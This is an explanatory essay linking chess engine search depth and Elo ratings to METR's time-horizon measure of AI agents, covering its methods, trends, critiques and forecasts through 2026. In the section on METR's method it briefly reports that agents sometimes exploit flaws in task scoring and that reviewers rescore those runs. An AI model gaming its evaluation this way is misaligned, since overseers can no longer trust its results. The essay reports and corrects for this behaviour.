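Internal look-ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network plays the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the same network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" ended in checkmate.

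Jenner's tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. The later layers had shifted towards safer play. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the internal numbers so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less, and the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

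The preference for safety helps in most games, but it can override a correct solution in a few positions. Much of the overriding happens in the last layer, which also raises the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268. With enough search, the full engine finds the overridden solutions again.

### How far people look ahead

People combine calculation and pattern recognition too, and psychologists have argued about which one makes a chess master. De Groot, the psychologist whom Shannon quoted, found that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players without looking much further ahead, which would make depth a poor measure of human skill. But *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) describes the question as still open after decades of research, partly because chess is too complex for precise estimates of how far a person plans.

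*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) studied people playing a version of four-in-a-row, which is simpler than chess but still rewards thinking several moves ahead. It fitted a computer model of search to the players' choices and used the model to estimate how deeply they planned. Depth increased with expertise and with more time per move. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the study as an important contribution to the debate over pattern recognition and search.

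The result supports using depth as a measure of skill within one simple game, but it doesn't show that depth alone causes the improvement. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers linked better planning to recognising patterns faster and more accurately. A player who quickly sees which moves deserve attention can follow them further in the same time, so depth and judgement improve together. The depth estimate also depends on the fitted model, because researchers can't count the positions a person considers as they can count an engine's nodes.

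Strong players also seem to be better at choosing when to calculate. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found that people think longer in positions where more thought is likely to help, and that stronger players do this more. Average depth would not measure this skill, because two players with the same average can spend their effort on very different positions.

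### Three meanings of horizon

"Horizon" can mean the lines a player explicitly searches, the future consequences its evaluation reflects, or the length of the plan it carries out. The three are easy to tell apart in chess endgames, because computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, including kings.

Programmers store the solutions in a tablebase, a file that gives the result of each position with perfect play. They build it backwards from final positions such as checkmates, working out which earlier positions lead to them. Many tablebases also record how many moves remain until mate.

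Thompson built a tablebase for king and queen against king and rook. Players had believed that the rook must stay close to its king, but the tablebase showed that it can often move far away and avoid capture for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against Belle within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Regan recounts that Browne failed at the first attempt, studied the ending at length, and then captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Browne had evaluated the ending correctly from the start, since he knew that the queen wins, but he had trouble carrying out the plan.

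With seven pieces, the longest forced mate takes 545 moves, or 1,088 plies when the losing side moves first. A program with the tablebase needs only one ply of search to play it. It looks up the position after each legal move and plays the winning move with the shortest distance to mate. In a real game the opponent could often claim a draw first, because the rules allow this after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

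A tablebase that records only "win", "draw" or "loss" still takes account of everything up to the end of the game, and a program using it will never throw away a win in a single move. But the tablebase doesn't record which winning moves make progress, so the program may move its pieces back and forth until the opponent claims a draw.

The transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates has a milder form of this problem. Its training data gave every forced mate the same value, 100%. In one game, a small version of the network passed over a mate in three and chose a move that led to mate in five. That move also wins, but the network keeps no record of its plan and may switch to another winning line on the next turn, and each delay gives it another chance to make a mistake.

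| Program | Lines searched | Consequences reflected in the evaluation | Plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablebase with distances to mate | 1 ply | up to 1,088 plies | up to 1,088 plies |
| Tablebase with results only | 1 ply | to the end of the game | may never finish |
| Transformer without Stockfish's help | first moves only | an approximation of Stockfish's search | sometimes fails to finish a won game |

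The length of a winning plan is also a poor guide to how hard it is to compute. The four pieces in Browne's ending can be placed in at most 64⁴, or about 17 million, ways, and there are twice that many positions if we count whose turn it is. A computer of the 1970s could solve them all. The seven-piece tablebase takes up 140 terabytes because it covers far more positions, not because some wins are long. A program that uses it can carry out a 545-move plan but can't use it to choose the first move of a game.

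## 2025 and 2026: measuring AI agents by the length of human tasks

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the task horizon in a March 2025 paper on long software tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it, not by the number of moves or steps.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The version it released in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. They come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning; RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research; and a set of very short software tasks. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

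METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the 2½ hours an ordinary average would give. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

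METR then connects a language model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. After adjusting the scaffold on a few practice tasks, METR runs the agent on every task in the suite, usually six to eight times, and records each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore those runs.

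Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes, and p is the agent's chance of success. The constant α is higher for a more capable agent, and the log odds of success fall by β each time the task length doubles. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with task length in place of the opponent's rating. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

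The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter.

### The fit for GPT-5

METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to recover the whole curve. At 50% the log odds are 0, and at 80% they are log(4), or 1.386. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.45 doublings, so

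β = 1.386 / 2.45 = 0.565
α = 0.565 × log₂(137) = 4.01

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 0.57. METR works in the opposite order, first choosing the α and β that best fit the passes and fails and then calculating the two horizons from them.

The logistic curve is a convenient choice and does not come from a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, compares it with a simpler rule in which the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The last column of the table applies that rule to GPT-5, starting from the same 50% horizon.

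| Human time for the task | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 9% | below 0.01% |

On the puzzles, both rules ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. They differ most on tasks far longer than the horizon, where the logistic curve predicts some success and the constant rate almost none.

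The 80% figure is also less reliable than the 50% one. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explained that the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall. Figures for higher success rates are even less reliable. The GPT-5 curve reaches 99% at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish such figures. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero.

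An agent's 50% success rate at its horizon comes partly from tasks it always solves or always fails, and partly from tasks it solves only some of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs had the same result, compared with about 60% if METR's curve gave the true chances and each run were independent. Running an agent again on the same task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

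### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

Combining short tasks does not make a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

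METR also bases the comparison on contractors who have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for a year would often need much less time.

Kwa warned against treating the horizon as the length of task people can delegate. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

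The meaning of a time horizon becomes unclear when it reaches months or years. Most projects of that length involve other people, and none of METR's tasks at the time of Kwa's note involved repeated exchanges with a person. Nobody has specified whether an agent with a three-year horizon would get the feedback an employee normally gets from a manager.

### From a seven-month doubling time to 3.6 months

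The 2025 paper covered models released since 2019. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. That is 10½ doublings in six years, or one every seven months. Extending this trend, METR predicted a horizon of 167 hours, one month of full-time work, in 2030.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
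| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes | – |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Growth sped up over this period. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In the nine months between the paper and Kwa's note, horizons grew about sixfold, doubling every 3½ months.

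By then, METR was running out of hard tasks. The original suite had about 170 tasks, and METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of those used in the calculation took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR (2026) reported that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty intervals for the best models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. No model had improved in the meantime, so this drop of about a fifth came from the change in tasks.

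The extra tasks were sufficient for only a few months. In January, METR researcher Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

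She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the interval around it was so wide. From 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is near or beyond the longest in the suite, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

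On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

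If a work week is 40 hours, the best horizon had reached the top of Cotra's January range with six weeks of the year left. The 167-hour horizon that METR had predicted for 2030 is two more doublings away, so at the new rate, agents would reach it in mid-2027. The 2025 forecast got the direction right, but agents improved about twice as fast as it assumed.

The update also tested models on work that a program cannot score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR still graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it graded the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical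 arguments.

These results show improvement on judgment tasks, but they don't give a doubling time, because METR has only a few such tasks and grades like "borderline" don't correspond to a number of hours. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. METR's 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes progress on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks that AI companies can most easily use for training.

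### How well METR knows the human times

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human task times used to calculate it, and these are least reliable for the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are also estimates, which is understandable because timing four people on a week-long task takes a month of skilled labour.

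Estimates of this kind can be far off. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need for 17 machine-learning tasks, and their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The post also gives its author's own estimates for three of the tasks, which were three to eight times shorter than the models'. Nobody had timed a researcher on the tasks, so there was no way to tell which estimates were closest.

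ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, for people who tried and failed, and for tasks that nobody completed. The results were:

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider.
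- Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more stable than the horizons because a constant error cancels out. If METR's contractors were all 2.3 times slower than the experts we have in mind, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, and GPT-5's corrected horizon would be one hour instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. But each horizon would still be the same multiple of the one before, so the doubling time would not change.

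An error that grows with task length distorts the measured growth rate. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 30 minutes to 32 hours in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If METR's time estimates are right for the short tasks but double the true time for the long ones, the true rise is only five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. Over the whole period since GPT-2, the same error would remove one doubling out of about sixteen, so it hardly affects the long-run trend, but it matters much more when judging whether progress has recently sped up.

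METR's researchers know about this problem. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizons of recent models would be longer than measured. The public data are not enough to test for this bias, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for more.

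Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter. METR's contractors had at most eight hours, and some gave up or submitted wrong answers. Someone who worked for eight hours without success would have needed more than eight. Kwa agrees that including these people would increase the measured task lengths, but says that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extends this into an objection to the 50% standard, arguing that there is little reason to expect people to succeed half the time on long tasks of arbitrary difficulty. If only a third of qualified people could finish a week-long task, an agent that finished it 45% of the time would outperform them, but the task would still lie beyond its horizon. METR's horizon compares the agent only with the people who succeeded. How much this matters for tasks that take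 a work week is unknown, because so few people have attempted them under METR's conditions.

### Equal steps in time and unequal steps in difficulty

To fit its curve, METR assumed that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Their statistical model estimates the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of all 26 AI models, then fits a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

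The curve rises almost steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is an easy step.

When an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly lengthen its measured horizon. For example, an agent might succeed on 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of half-hour tasks, crossing 50% at about eight minutes. A slightly better agent that succeeds five percentage points more often at every length would cross 50% at 30 minutes. Its horizon would be nearly four times as long, though a user might not notice the improvement.

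Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on task families they had not used to fit it. It predicted success better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain. The improvement was mostly in models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same.

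They also calculated a plain ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight line seems to measure general ability on the suite very well, even where it converts that ability into minutes incorrectly. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether models are getting better, but less so for someone who wants to know which tasks a model can do.

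Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they call entirely empirical. But they see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay roughly linear beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take about 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between one week and one month, horizons would pass through that range very quickly. If it rose steeply, horizons would stall even while the models kept improving at the same rate. In a 2026 research note, METR considered it relatively unlikely that separating human time from difficulty would move the results outside its intervals. That judgment was about the existing tasks, and the intervals for the best models were already very wide.

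### Other kinds of work

METR's main figures come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When its researchers applied the same method elsewhere, they found horizons of similar length in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those tasks. Kwa also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found exponential growth in other domains too, so the domains differed mainly in the length of their horizons.

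In some kinds of work the measure fails altogether, because it works only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR found only a weak relation between length and difficulty in questions about videos. OpenAI found no correlation between success and price in SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success hardly depends on length, the curve is almost flat and its 50% point has little meaning.

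The horizon also depends on whether the model can use tools and write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without written reasoning. The result was in line with the UK AI Security Institute's 30-minute estimate, which was based only on mathematics. The same forecasters had predicted, from data up to April 2026, a horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so this forecast was also much too slow. With tools and written reasoning, the model's horizon is about a work week, some 80 times longer, though the tasks were also different.

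Even within software, agents' measured performance depends on the kind of task and how it is scored. In METR's original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still need a lot of work before a project could use it.

### Horizons at work inside OpenAI and Google

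In late 2026 two AI companies published data about their own employees' tasks. OpenAI reported in a blog post on November 18 that its models did worse on its staff's real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Google included figures on internal work in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, the document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

Three days after OpenAI's post, the author and investor Ramez Naam used both documents to argue that the best-known horizon charts are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. According to Faisal's summary, the workplace horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam estimates that the same models' benchmark horizons are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The scenario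 *AI 2027*, which forecast rapid automation of AI research, implies horizons more than 110 times longer than either company's figure.

Naam's benchmark horizons come from converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, into hours. They are not METR measurements, and critics objected that the index might not be the best measure. We can check the conversion roughly against METR's November update. Naam's estimate for the best model on September 1 is 26.7 hours at 80% success, while METR's horizon of about a work week is at 50%. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, METR's 80% horizon would be 5½ times shorter, or a little over seven hours.

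On this calculation, Naam's extrapolation for September is nearly four times too long, but seven hours is still almost 50 times longer than Google's 9 minutes. The objection casts doubt on the most extreme ratios, including the 177 that Naam gets by dividing 26.7 hours by Google's figure, but it doesn't explain most of the gap.

Another reply is that employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do as described, and these requests affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. GPT-5's curve reaches 80% at 25 minutes but 94% at about 5 minutes, so its workplace horizon would be five times shorter with no change in the agent. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. METR removes flawed tasks from its suite, so the share of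 impossible requests at each company could account for a good part of the difference.

The two horizons are also based on how long tasks take different kinds of people. METR times newcomers, while a company's records presumably reflect employees who know the code. If an employee needs 16 minutes for a task that would take one of METR's contractors an hour, OpenAI's 16-minute horizon becomes an hour on METR's scale, and the ratio falls from 33 to about 9. That factor of four is hypothetical, but METR warns that its times overestimate what an expert in everyday work would need.

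Together, these effects could greatly reduce the ratio. The finding would remain, though, because OpenAI reaches the same conclusion about its own models and METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks. The data can't show how much of the gap comes from weaker performance and how much from the way each side defines a task, its length and success.

Naam's argument about growth is potentially more serious, because slower growth would lengthen the doubling time, whereas a constant gap would not change it. He reports that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Faisal says the gap with *AI 2027* has roughly tripled since June. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows only 2.2-fold in four months. For the gap to triple while the workplace horizon was also growing, the *AI 2027* curve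 must have risen faster than METR's trend. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against *AI 2027* than against METR. Four months of data from one company is also very little, particularly if employees gave the models harder tasks as the models improved.

Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts earlier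 as a result. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

A twofold speedup is consistent with a workplace horizon of a few minutes, because an agent that reliably handles only short tasks can still save a lot of time if people give it hundreds of them a day and can check the results quickly. According to Kwa's note, converting one quantity into the other would require a record, for tasks of each length, of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand.

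## What the engine record implies for task horizons

METR calculates a task horizon in much the same way that chess testers calculate a rating. It starts from passes and fails, as Elo's system starts from wins and losses, and finds the number that best predicts them. An agent may pass a task by any method and in any number of steps, so a task horizon is not a search depth, though both seem to measure how far ahead a system can work.

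The closest equivalents of search depth are the number of steps an agent takes, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it generates and the hours it runs unattended. All three can grow without better results, and an agent that wastes effort scores higher on them than one that finishes the same task quickly.

METR's task horizon is measured in human time, whereas a chess engine's rating depends on opponents whose own ratings come from the games they have played. METR sets a task's length by how long people need to complete it, which is only a proxy for how hard the task is for an AI.

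### Converting a horizon into Elo points

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) points out that Elo's formula is essentially the one exam designers use to relate a student's ability to a question's difficulty. We can therefore treat an agent as a player and a task as its opponent.

In Elo's system, a rating lead of D points gives the stronger player log odds of

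D × ln(10) / 400, or D / 174.

In METR's curve, an agent with horizon h attempts a task of length t with log odds of

b × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where b is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. If the agent's horizon doubles and the task stays the same, the log odds rise by b. One doubling of the horizon is therefore worth 174 × b Elo points.

For GPT-5, b is 0.565, so each doubling of task length adds about 98 Elo points of difficulty. A 40-hour task is 4.1 doublings longer than GPT-5's horizon, so it is equivalent to an opponent rated 405 points higher. Elo's formula gives GPT-5 a 9% chance of completing it, as does METR's curve.

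The conversion applies to an average task of a given length. On a particular task, an agent usually passes every run or fails every run, so an improvement may leave its success rate unchanged or raise it from 0% to 100%. The points also can't be compared with chess ratings, because the opponents are different.

On this scale, an exponential trend in horizons is a straight line. Doubling every seven months adds about 170 points a year, and doubling every 3.6 months adds about 330. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the unit. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined. At GPT-5's slope, it added about 130 Elo points, compared with nearly 1,300 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

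Lewis thinks the logarithmic picture is closer to what people mean by ability, because human completion times grow exponentially with difficulty. But he doesn't regard it as a true scale of capability either. The choice matters less for predicting which tasks an agent will pass, since both pictures give the same predictions.

### Whether a higher horizon means a stronger agent

On METR's tasks, the time horizon ranks agents built by different companies. This already makes it more useful for comparing systems than search depth was, since depth reliably ranked only copies of the same engine.

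An agent could still score well by remembering answers. This is why Grottling rejected test positions for the Swedish chess list. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, checked 35 task families from METR's original suite and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry re-estimated models' time horizons without the public tasks, whose answers models might have memorised. Most horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate. Memorised answers therefore don't explain the general rise in horizons, but removing a few tasks can shift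 the leading model's horizon by the equivalent of 70 Elo points.

### Unequal steps

A doubling of the horizon, like an extra ply, is worth more in some ranges than in others. On tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with length, b is close to zero and a doubling is worth very few points.

Chess testers could measure the change because they had ratings as well as search depths. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores can serve as ratings for agents, but they come from the same tasks as the horizons, so they are not independent evidence. The best agents have now passed the longest tasks in those data, so we can't assume that the doubling from one week to two will be worth 98 points.

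A change in the kind of task can also look like a change in the rate of progress. Lewis suspects that this explains the speed-up in METR's chart in 2024, around the time when models moved from METR's shortest tasks, which need a single action, to tasks that need many. Suppose one agent gets each action right 90% of the time and another 95%. Their success rates differ by five percentage points on a single action, but by 25 points on a task of ten actions (35% and 60%). Steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up when agents reached the longer tasks.

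*METR Time Horizons* treats the speed-up as real, partly because Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Lewis replies that Epoch's index added many new mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks at about that time, just as companies released models trained to reason. The two measures may therefore share a distortion. He says his evidence is far from conclusive.

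The Swedish testers settled a similar question about their 2008 jump by running the new engine on the old computer. The dispute over 2024 matters less for forecasts than it seems, because leading agents moved past the shortest tasks long ago and only the later rate is relevant to them.

### Scaffolds and token budgets

A chess rating describes a program running on a particular computer at a particular time limit, just as a horizon describes a model with a particular scaffold and token budget. METR chooses the scaffold separately for each model and checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens.

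This resembles the Swedish list, which let hardware improve along with the programs. It is useful for knowing what agents can do now, but the trend includes better scaffolds and higher spending as well as better models. *METR Time Horizons* mentions Toby Ord's argument that extra computation during use drove most of the recent gains, which would mean a slowdown once costs became too high. Ryan Greenblatt has disputed this argument.

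CCRL handled the problem by giving every engine roughly the same amount of computation. Testers could do the same with agents, but equal token budgets would not equalize computation, because a large model uses more of it per token than a small one. Counting positions searched had the same flaw when AlphaZero played Stockfish, since AlphaZero used more computation per position. Giving each agent the same amount of money to spend would be fairer than giving each the same number of tokens.

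Researchers could also measure how much an agent gains each time its budget doubles. If the gain shrinks with each doubling, as it did for chess engines, horizons that rose through higher spending will become steadily more expensive to extend.

### When the hard tasks run out

Chess testers never ran out of strong opponents, because the engines improved together. METR, however, has to write harder tasks, and until it does, its estimates of the best agents' horizons depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

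A strictly better record can lower a model's 50% horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its 50% point further out.

An extra success can lower a model's horizon because METR fits a separate slope to each model, whereas an extra win can't lower an Elo rating in this way. The separate slopes also mean that a doubling corresponds to a different number of Elo points for each model. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, which makes a doubling equal to about 70 points. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5 is then about 165 points on tasks at GPT-5's horizon and 235 on twelve-hour tasks.

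Using one slope for all models removes both problems. An extra success then always raises the horizon, and the gap between two models is the same at every task length. Barry also found that this version made the best predictions on families of tasks left out of the fit.

Some of METR's longest tasks are probably among the longest because somebody overestimated how long they take humans, just as luck helped put new leaders at the top of the Swedish list. Barry's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

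Longer tasks help measure growth only if testers can connect the new results to the old. METR found a long-run doubling time of 196 days with each of its first two task suites, but it reused the first suite's estimates for the three earliest models when it calculated the second trend. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

Future measures may not use human hours. The discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests training AI judges to estimate difficulty or collecting data from real work. Kinniment and colleagues already report a second index, MCI, alongside the horizon. Such measures could track progress further, but without human hours they would be harder to understand than the original chart.

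### Forecasts from the horizon

The 1990 chess forecast used one rule to predict how deep the machine would search and another to predict how strong that depth would make it. Forecasts of task horizons have the same two parts, and in both cases the second part is weaker.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used horizons to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system for which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, because new measurements showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

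The first change follows from data about horizons. The second is a judgment about what a given horizon implies about capability, and it brings the forecast forward by about six months if horizons double every four months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would indicate an Automated Coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

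That is a reasonable change, because uplift is closer to the outcome they want to predict. The two measures have not tracked each other closely. According to Lewis, the best horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while the effect measured in METR's studies of programmers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats.

### A change of method

When programmers changed their methods, search depth stopped being a useful guide to engine strength, but ratings still ranked the engines. We should expect the task horizon likewise to remain a usable measure for a new kind of AI, since it depends only on results. But such an AI could break the trend in horizons. Neural networks broke the rating trend in Go, though they hardly changed it in chess.

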